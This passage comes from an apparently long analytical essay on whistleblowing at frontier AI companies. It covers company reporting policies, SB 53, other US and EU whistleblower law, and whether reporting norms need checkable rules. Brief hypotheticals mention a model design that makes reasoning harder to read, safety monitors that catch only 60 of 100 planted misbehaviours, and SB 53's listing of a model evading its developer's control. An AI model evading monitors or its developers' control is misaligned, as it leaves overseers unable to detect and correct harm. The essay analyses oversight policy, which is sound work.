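Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI even though outsiders can't read most of its policy. For example, it earned full marks for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media, based largely on its own description of its policy. Google may well have a good policy, but a company can gain points by describing a rule that its staff have never seen anyone apply.

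The scores should be read with some care even where the policy is public. The Institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI only 2 points for protecting reports that the company had misled regulators, evaluators or the public, compared with 10 for Anthropic, Google and Meta. That low score matters more if OpenAI misleads METR without breaking the law than if it makes a false statement to California, which it would have to treat as misconduct if the statement broke the law. Differences of a few tenths between the averages mean very little.

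OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the only three companies that answered the survey's questions on whistleblowing, all reported that their investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, though outsiders cannot easily check this. The Institute was less impressed with the independence of the people or departments that receive reports, giving Anthropic 5 points and OpenAI and Meta 3 each.

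Meta says the protocol it is developing will let staff report breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wish. All reports will ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer presumably wants Meta's models to succeed, and so has a conflict much like that of Anthropic's officer. Meta also scored zero on whether it exempts safety reports from non-disparagement agreements, and it has enforced such an agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

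xAI has said that its employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. A skipped test might never qualify, because nobody knows whether a threat exists until someone runs the test.

### Publishing policies and results

The Future of Life Institute separates companies that reveal nothing about their whistleblowing system from those that publish fragments and those that publish the full policy. Within the last group, it looks for two further things:

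- Outsiders can examine the details without needing internal documents.
- The company publishes results, including how many reports it received, what they were about and what it did about them. Ideally it also says how many were anonymous, how often people appealed, and whether staff know about the system and trust it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies, but none of the nine companies earned any points for regularly measuring how well its system works. The Institute praises some large companies for being open about internal whistleblowing, including some that publish annual statistics. Microsoft, which the index doesn't grade, is among the companies praised, so a technology company can evidently be more open about this than most AI developers are.

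The survey asked companies with private policies to explain why. Meta replied that its policy is available to all its personnel and summarised in its code of conduct. Neither is a reason to withhold the full policy from outsiders. When Anthropic's reporting policy was still private, a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the worst likely result of publishing it was some unfair criticism. The same discussion produced a compromise in which the company would show the policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it.

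Companies may have better reasons that they haven't given. A lawyer might worry that a former employee will quote the policy in court, though staff can already quote a policy they have read at work. A general account of who receives complaints and how quickly they reply is unlikely to reveal trade secrets.

The case for keeping results private is stronger, because published results can reveal who reported when there are few reports. If a developer announced that it had confirmed one report about its biological testing in the spring, people on that team would try to guess who sent it. A yearly total covering all subjects would reduce the risk, and a company with very few reports could give a range. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates for its board on the reports it receives, so producing a yearly total would take little extra work.

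The outcomes of reports would be more informative than their number. Suppose OpenAI reviewed 50 safety concerns in a year and closed 48 because the appropriate people had already made the decision in question. An engineer considering whether to report another concern would learn more from those figures than from the promise to take her seriously. The high closure rate wouldn't prove that the reviews were a formality, since the other two cases might have been the only ones that needed correcting. An outsider would have to read a sample of the closed cases to judge that.

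## When does the law protect an AI developer's employee?

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against staff who report, but each company judges for itself whether it has kept that promise. An employee who thinks her company has broken it can go to court, where her chances depend on what she reported, whom she told and which statute covers her.

### Proving retaliation

Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a required safety test never ran, and the company dismisses her a month later. To win a typical American retaliation claim, she has to prove four things:

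1. The law protected her report.
2. The people who dismissed her knew about it.
3. The company treated her badly enough for the law to count it. Dismissal is bad enough, but being left out of meetings may not be.
4. The report helped cause that treatment.

Most statutes protect an employee who reasonably believes what she reports, so if she reports that a test was skipped, she doesn't lose just because it was in fact run. If she reports anonymously, it is harder for her to prove that the company knew she made the report, because a manager who guessed can deny it.

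The hardest part is usually proving that the report caused the punishment, because the company will have another explanation. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much an employee has to prove about that cause. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor had recently given him a strong review, but told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him. UBS dismissed him in 2012.

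Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Under the Act, the employee must first show that his report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. An appeals court had also required Murray to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so a manager can break the law even if he likes the employee and dismisses him only to keep the trading desk happy.

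The second stage helps employees a lot. Suppose jurors think there is a 60% chance that the engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. She passes the first stage because 60% is more likely than not, but the company fails the second because 65% is not clear and convincing. (Courts don't set a number for that standard, but 75% is a rough illustration.) The company would win if it only had to show that its explanation was more likely than not.

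Murray's case also shows how slowly these cases can move. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out his $903,300 verdict a second time, along with $1.77 million for legal bills. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025), so jurors can't find for an employee merely because whistleblowing tends to get people fired. In November 2025, more than 13 years after Murray lost his job, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025).

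### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 uses the same two stages. If one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed sued under SB 53 and passed the first stage, OpenAI would have to tell the court what the alleged breach of trust was and prove that it would also have dismissed a colleague who did the same thing but had never raised a concern.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But Anthropic has published a framework for complying with the law, so it evidently expects to be covered.

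SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss. LawAI points out that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent such thefts. The definition could also be read to cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. No court appears to have settled the question, so an engineer near the boundary has to decide whether to report without knowing if she is a covered employee.

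A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer that skips a biological-weapons test its framework requires now breaks state law. It also breaks the law if it submits a materially false statement about the test, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This could cover the design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, because SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one of those risks. The risk would still have to meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

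The statute requires reasonable cause to believe that the risk is foreseeable and material, not proof that the deaths would happen. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, was therefore a little too pessimistic when she told the San Francisco Public Press that someone would need "a crystal ball" to meet this test. Still, a researcher may not want to risk her job on a judge's view of an unfamiliar technology, and LawAI worries that the high threshold will keep people quiet.

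The law protects her reports only if they go to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must provide monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

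SB 53 does not protect every employee who is entitled to use the internal reporting channel. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but the law forbids retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identifies and punishes her. The law does not explicitly stop the company from trying to identify her, and it does not stop the company from putting an executive who approved the release in charge of the channel.

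If the company retaliates, she can sue, and the court can make it pay her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, block a dismissal while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force even if the company appeals, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated. An injunction is probably the law's most useful remedy for someone who might otherwise wait as long as Murray did.

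A lawsuit by the employee is a much more serious threat to the company than the state's own penalty, but only if she is willing to bring one. LawAI puts the state's penalty at up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. These totals should give the public some idea of how often staff report externally, but not how often they report within the company.

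### What the late amendments removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press traced the final law's narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, about three weeks before the governor signed the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was asked soon after it passed why the definition had been narrowed, and said he couldn't recall the details.

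Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that giving these protections to too many people would lead to more unfair use of them, and that companies feared losing trade secrets. The concern about secrets is reasonable, but the law protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and public authorities, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a skipped test seems no more likely to endanger a trade secret than an employee who does the same.

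Leaving out contractors also excludes people who are well placed to notice a problem. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). According to the Public Press, American laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover any safety hazard.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a qualifying danger before anything has gone wrong. The statute therefore also doesn't support the newspaper's description of it as protecting most warnings only after someone has been hurt. Most of the incidents the statute lists involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not when they may report.

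### Everyone else on the payroll

Other employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower rule, which SB 53 leaves in place. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* reproduces its opening part. If an employee reasonably believes something violates a statute or regulation, she may report it to a government agency, a person with authority over her or a colleague who can investigate, whether or not reporting is part of her job.

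Together, SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect more employees than the criticism of SB 53 implies. A product engineer who learns that another team skipped the biological-weapons test probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53. But because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, she would be reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 protects her. If she reports the new design, which breaks no law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, even if she understands the danger as well as anyone on the safety team.

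### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves whistleblower protection to existing state law, as the San Francisco Public Press explains. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers current and former employees and contractors. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a serious risk to one person can be enough. An engineer in New York who objects to the new design therefore has a better claim than a colleague in San Francisco with the same job and evidence. Before going to a public body, she normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

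Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they describe New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception, because its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025. Employees there have this protection whether or not SB 315, the state's AI safety legislation, adds more.

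### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than any of these American laws. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who make reports, as well as colleagues who help them and relatives who might face retaliation at work. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect relatives, even though couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

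The directive applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. For the about eight months in between, people who reported AI Act breaches to the Office could count on the directive's protection only if the same conduct also broke another law it covered, such as the rules on product safety.

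An employee may report to her company or go straight to the authorities. She can also go to the press or the public and keep her protection, provided that one of the following is true:

- She has already reported to the authorities, and they have not taken appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
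- She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that they are unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because they are colluding with the company.

The burden of proof is also lighter than in *Murray*. If she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify it. In the earlier example, she wouldn't need to persuade anyone that there was a 60% chance her report contributed.

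The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a biological-weapons test could well be covered. The new design might be covered too, if it left the company unable to assess a risk as the Act requires. That argument is more promising than any available to a product engineer in California.

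Most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, which limits how much the EU's whistleblower directive helps them. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but the directive takes effect through member states' national laws, and she would struggle to use those laws against an American employer that dismissed her in California.

### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give American staff a federal right that doesn't depend on their state. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. The Legal 500 says it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues say that only a later version would cover contractors.

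The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities", meaning lapses that could let someone steal AI technology or a foreign power acquire it. The memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote to OpenAI board members about foreign spies would be a good example of a report about one, although he lost his job before the bill existed. The bill also covers violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody can show that 50 people might die.

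According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, a worker could report to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and if she suffered retaliation she could get her job back with double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar companies from making staff agree in advance to take such disputes to private arbitration. The bill offers no rewards. Double back pay may not make up for lost equity. If a worker earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for two years, doubling her back pay adds $600,000, well short of a $2 million shareholding.

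In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers and may be receptive, since half of the original sponsors are Democrats.

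Grassley and Chris Coons also introduced nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late November, lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the final bill.

### Could Congress weaken state protection?

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could preempt, or override, state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive under that version, unless the final bill contained stronger ones.

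A broader preemption law could weaken those protections without mentioning whistleblowers. Suppose Congress cancelled SB 53's requirement that companies follow their safety frameworks but left section 1102.5 alone. The product engineer would still be protected when reporting violations of the law, but skipping the test would no longer be a violation. If Congress replaced the state duty with a similar federal one, she would keep her protection, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes. So the effect of a preemption bill on employees who report depends largely on whether it replaces the safety duties it removes.

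If a court overturned SB 53's safety duties, the product engineer would have the same problem. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

### Reports to the securities regulator

Anyone in the United States who suspects a breach of securities law can report it to the SEC. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding such a report, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (Debevoise, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026). Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley protection that Murray used, the rule is not limited to publicly traded companies. It could therefore apply to an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms if the agreement deterred someone from going to the SEC.

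The rule helps with safety problems only when they also involve investors. Skipping a test doesn't by itself break securities law, but a company may break it by telling investors that every model passed its required tests when it knows one test was never run. The employee could then give the SEC the test logs and the investor presentation. If the case led to penalties of more than $1 million, she might receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, whereas SB 53 offers her no share of its fines.

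The SEC has recently put less effort into enforcing the rule and paying awards. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, reports that awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. It warns that a company relying on lax enforcement is taking a risk, because the time limit for bringing fraud cases will outlast the current administration.

### Who can tell whom

The table shows which of the main laws could protect four people who work with an AI developer. "Section 1102.5" covers only reports of illegal conduct, "New York" applies to people who work in that state, and "EU" covers breaches of EU law by companies under its member states' jurisdiction. The federal bill is in brackets because it hasn't passed.

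| Reporter | Company | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | SB 53, section 1102.5, New York, EU (federal bill) | The same, and the SEC rule for securities matters | None | EU, on conditions |
| Product engineer | Section 1102.5, New York, EU (federal bill) | The same, and the SEC rule | None | EU, on conditions |
| Contractor | New York, EU (federal bill, though accounts differ) | The same, and the SEC rule | None | EU, on conditions |
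| Former employee | New York, EU; unclear in California (federal bill) | The same, and the SEC rule | None | EU, on conditions |

A ban on dismissal does little for a former employee, who has more to fear from a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement or from losing her equity. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making protected reports, but it doesn't specify whether this prohibition still applies after she leaves.

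The column for evaluators is empty, which is awkward now that OpenAI and Anthropic are inviting evaluators in. SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient, so even if Tomek Korbak is right that he lost his job because of his contact with METR, he would probably have to show that something he told a manager or a public authority also contributed to his dismissal. The EU's directive partly solves this by letting a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed METR, an employee in Europe who told METR about a skipped test would be making a protected internal report.

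## Do reporting norms need objective content?

An engineer in New York who reports a dangerous model design can be legally protected even if nobody has broken a rule. Her employer might still complain that the report isn't objective, which could mean any of three things.

A company that calls an employee's objection to a design subjective could mean that nobody else can check what she says. A skipped biological-weapons test is objective in this sense, because anyone who can open the logs can see whether it ran. The company could instead mean that a sensible colleague with the same information wouldn't share her belief. Whether such a colleague would share it is the test of reasonable belief in most whistleblower laws. Or the company could mean that there are only opinions, not facts, about whether the design is morally wrong. Moral realists think such facts exist whatever anyone believes,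 and antirealists deny it.

The design whose monitors catch only 60 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour raises all three questions. Others can check that number by repeating the exercise. Sensible colleagues could disagree about whether 60 is too few. Repeating the exercise won't answer the moral question of whether it is wrong to expose the public to the remaining risk.

### The argument for checkable rules

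The argument that staff should report only breaches others can check has three premises:

1. People must know beforehand what they are forbidden to do.
2. An investigator must be able to confirm that somebody did it.
3. A reporter must be able to show that her report was justified.

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), offers the best support for the first premise. It distinguishes legal commands by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. If the law instead sets a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides after the event what was reasonable. People are more likely to comply with a command if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

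Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Suppose a developer needs 300 hours to write a detailed rule on biological-weapons testing, and each team needs one hour to apply it. A standard that requires "adequate" testing takes 20 hours to write, but each team spends 15 hours working out what counts as adequate. The rule takes less time overall if teams will apply it more than 20 times. A test that teams run on every version of a model is therefore worth writing a rule for, but a choice of architecture that comes up once every two years may not be.

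*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question of timing from the question of detail. Lawmakers can set one speed limit or forty, and a court applying a standard can draw equally fine distinctions. Timing matters more to a witness, because a careful judgment made three years later can't help her decide whether to report a colleague today.

The other two premises concern what happens after she reports. If the log is empty, the manager who cancelled the test can't easily call the matter a difference of opinion. She can also point to the log if he accuses her of malice.

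### Choosing not to know

Another drawback of vague duties is that people behave worse when they can avoid learning what harm they do. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, tested this with a choice about money. Participants could take $6 and leave a third party $1, or take $5 and leave the third party $5 (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most chose the even split.

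In another version, participants didn't know how their choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Some preferred not to know, and fair choices became less common. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports the same result from a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

For a manager at an AI developer, the test log is something like that button. If his only duty is to make sure testing is adequate, he can leave the log unopened and truthfully say that he knew of no problem. He loses that excuse if he has to read the log and sign a statement that the test ran.

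Asking a second manager to sign may not help. In a further version of the experiment, two people chose together, and the third party suffered only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone, since neither would be solely to blame. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a review of such experiments, also notes that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of one's peers share them. For example, if everyone on a team calls the test a formality, nobody has to defend that view.

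These participants were dividing a few dollars, and none had to decide whether to report anyone. They were uncertain about the consequences of a choice, but the meaning of a rule was never in doubt. The experiments therefore support giving managers a duty to find out what happened more than they support precise rules in general.

### Punishment and reporting need different things

The three premises make a good case that a company should have a checkable breach before it punishes anyone. It would be unfair to dismiss a researcher for choosing an architecture that nobody had forbidden, but the company can listen to a colleague who thinks the architecture is dangerous without being unfair to the researcher.

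An investigator can also confirm facts without confirming a breach. For example, he can repeat the monitoring exercise and find that the monitors catch only 60 cases in 100. The reporter can justify herself by showing what she saw and why a sensible colleague would worry about it, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

In other industries, people can report hazards without accusing anyone. NASA collects pilots' accounts of near misses, and American law protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. A worker who finds a cracked rail doesn't need to know whose job it was to inspect it. Other people can check the crack, so hazard reporting is a better model for AI developers than a system that accepts any feeling of unease.

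If staff could report only breaches, they would also have to wait for someone to write a rule against a new problem before they could report it. This matters a great deal because a new model may be able to do things that nobody thought to forbid. Precise rules are also easier to evade. If a developer requires 500 questions in its biological-weapons test, a team in a hurry can choose 500 easy ones. If the rule requires testing the final version of a model, the team can test it and then change it the next day. In Kaplow's terms, such rules are underinclusive because they permit conduct that defeats their purpose.

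A vaguer duty to test properly would rule out choosing easy questions, but staff would argue about what "properly" means. A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing the number and type of questions and separately requiring staff to report anything they know of that makes the result misleading. A team that chose easy questions would then break the reporting requirement even if it used the right number and type.

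### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why they kept flying the shuttle.

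The original design didn't allow for any erosion of the O-rings. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it and accepted it because they decided the seal had enough margin to work anyway. Later flights came back with more damage, and they found reasons to accept that too. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

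Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers largely followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken rules to meet a schedule. An engineer who could report only rule violations would therefore have had little to report.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it allows the share of misbehaviour its monitors catch to fall by up to five percentage points with each new model. If they catch 90% at the start, they could be catching 60% after six releases without any release breaking the rule. A fixed minimum of 80% would stop the decline after the second release, provided that the team being measured can't lower the minimum.

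The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because the forecast temperature was much lower than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern but knew the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Vaughan argues that people in NASA's technical culture expected numbers, so they gave little weight to a warning based on a few observations and an engineer's judgement.

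So a demand for objective evidence helped to defeat a warning that was correct. But better evidence was available. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings and left out most of the undamaged ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all of them. The O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. (That flatters the case a little, because the investigators could choose the 65-degree line after seeing the data.)

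Boisjoly needed more time and somebody to help him investigate. A company that takes reports of danger seriously can give a worried engineer both, instead of demanding proof up front. It can also decide in advance who has to prove what. Thiokol's engineers were used to showing that a launch was safe, but that night they felt that NASA wanted them to show it was unsafe.

### Anthropic rewrites its thresholds

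Unlike NASA, which could take its joint apart after each flight, Anthropic tried to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the results. From 2023 the company's safety framework rested on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It described the safeguards for the nearer capability levels in detail and left those for the most advanced levels largely undefined.

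The company says the detailed part of its policy worked. To meet its standard for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, it built classifiers that block dangerous content, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Companies tend to judge their own policies generously, but engineers plausibly work faster when they know what they have to build.

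The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

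If an engineer thought that a model had crossed the threshold and a manager disagreed, neither could therefore have proved their case. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards in doubtful cases. That was cautious, but it depended on the company's judgement, which a threshold is supposed to replace.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Staff can now report a failure to publish a risk report as a breach, but not a missed roadmap goal, because the goals are nonbinding. Some of the commitments that staff can check have therefore shifted from what Anthropic does about a danger to what it tells people.

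The change has a reasonable defence. Anthropic says some of the safeguards it once had in mind might be impossible for a single company, and it cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. A rule that nobody can follow also does harm, because staff get used to seeing it broken. Still, Anthropic itself decided what would replace the rules it had found too hard to keep.

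One of Anthropic's new goals, to keep central records of all its critical AI development, could matter a great deal to whistleblowers. AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The records would make a skipped test easy to prove, but they might also show who had looked at another team's test logs just before an anonymous complaint arrived.

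### Should a company's own promises count?

If a company can rewrite its policy, it seems odd to make an employee's legal protection depend on what the policy contains. A draft of California's report on frontier AI seemed to do this by suggesting protection for people who report risky conduct that violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected to this limit in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments that LawAI published but that give only their own views. They said the limit would be highly unusual and thought it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

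Suppose one developer promises to run 20 safety tests and skips one, while a competitor promises five and runs them all. If the law protects only reports of broken policies, staff at the first company can safely report the missing test, but staff at the second have nothing they can safely report, even though their company ran 14 fewer tests. The law would also give the competitor a reason not to promise more tests.

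Bullock and Arnold would prefer to protect anyone who reasonably believes that there is a substantial and specific danger. They don't oppose protecting someone who reports that a company broke its own policy, but they oppose making such a breach a requirement for protection. Because someone has to judge how serious the danger is under their standard, they also recommend a secure government office or hotline with set procedures for receiving and acting on AI disclosures.

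The opposing argument is that a published promise should be enforceable. A developer gains from publishing a safety framework, since customers, investors and legislators may trust it more. If its staff can't safely reveal that it ignores the framework, those outsiders may be relying on a promise the developer doesn't keep. SB 53 partly addresses this by making large developers' frameworks binding, though a developer can still write an undemanding one.

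The two positions are compatible. A law can protect both reports of serious danger, whatever the company has promised, and reports of broken promises. The company with five tests would then gain less from promising so few, because staff could still report a danger that those tests didn't cover. It would keep some advantage, since a broken promise is easier to prove than a danger.

### Clear secrecy rules and vague safety duties

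That difference in proof can work against the person who reports. When OpenAI suspects someone of using an unapproved app, its investigators can often confirm the breach by looking at a phone. But OpenAI asks staff who dislike a safety decision to consider whether the decision was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate", which nobody can confirm from a log.

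OpenAI encourages staff to report possible misconduct even when they aren't sure it qualifies. But it warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and a report about a vague duty is likely to be vague.

When some breaches are easier to prove than others, punishment can be lopsided even if everyone involved is fair. Suppose staff at a developer break its confidentiality rules 50 times in a year and its safety duties 50 times, and investigators can prove 45 of the confidentiality breaches but only five of the safety breaches. If the company punishes every breach it can prove, it will punish nine confidentiality breaches for every safety breach. Staff are likely to conclude that the company cares more about confidentiality than safety.

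The company could write an exception to its confidentiality rules that is as clear as the rules themselves, naming the evaluators and agencies staff may contact, the information they may share and the apps they may use. Making the rules vaguer instead would leave staff afraid to say anything to outsiders. The company could also make some of its safety duties more precise. It can't define a safe architecture in advance, but it can require a named executive to see the monitoring results before approving one and to write down why he accepted them. An engineer could then report that the explanation is missing, which is much easier to prove than a bad decision.

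### Norms that rest on expectations

Reporting norms do not require moral truths. A company can require a test, and staff can check that it ran, whatever they think about the foundations of ethics. A reporting norm also has to motivate people, and some philosophers have explained, without appealing to moral facts, how norms can do that.

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis analysed regularities such as driving on one side of the road. Each driver keeps to the right because she expects the others to, and prefers to do so as long as they do. Everyone would have done just as well on the left. No moral fact makes the right-hand side correct, and hardly anyone needs the threat of a fine to stay on it.

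Lewis's account of convention fits part of a reporting system. It may not matter much whether staff take safety worries to the compliance team or to a board committee, as long as everyone uses the same place and somebody there expects the reports. But the account fits the act of reporting poorly. A driver wants to drive on the same side as everyone else, whereas a witness may be happy to stay silent while a colleague takes the risk of reporting.

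In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm they are tempted to break if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Either belief can be false. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers privately approve of reporting a skipped test, but each believes that only 30 do. They may all keep quiet out of fear of colleagues who would have supported them. The company could change this by publishing the results of an anonymous survey, without changing anyone's values.

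The survey might not be enough, though. In a later experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people who were dividing money what earlier participants had done and what those participants had thought was right. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow what others had done. If engineers learn that 80% of their colleagues approve of reporting but that nobody has reported anything for two years, the second fact may influence them more.

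Expectations can support bad norms as easily as good ones. Police officers who protect a corrupt partner also expect their colleagues to do the same and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. To call their norm worse than a norm of reporting, we need a reason other than those expectations, such as the harm it does to the people the officers are supposed to protect. A realist will add that this harm is objectively wrong. An antirealist can object to the harm just as strongly while denying that the objection describes a fact independent of human minds.

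### Does it help to believe in moral truth?

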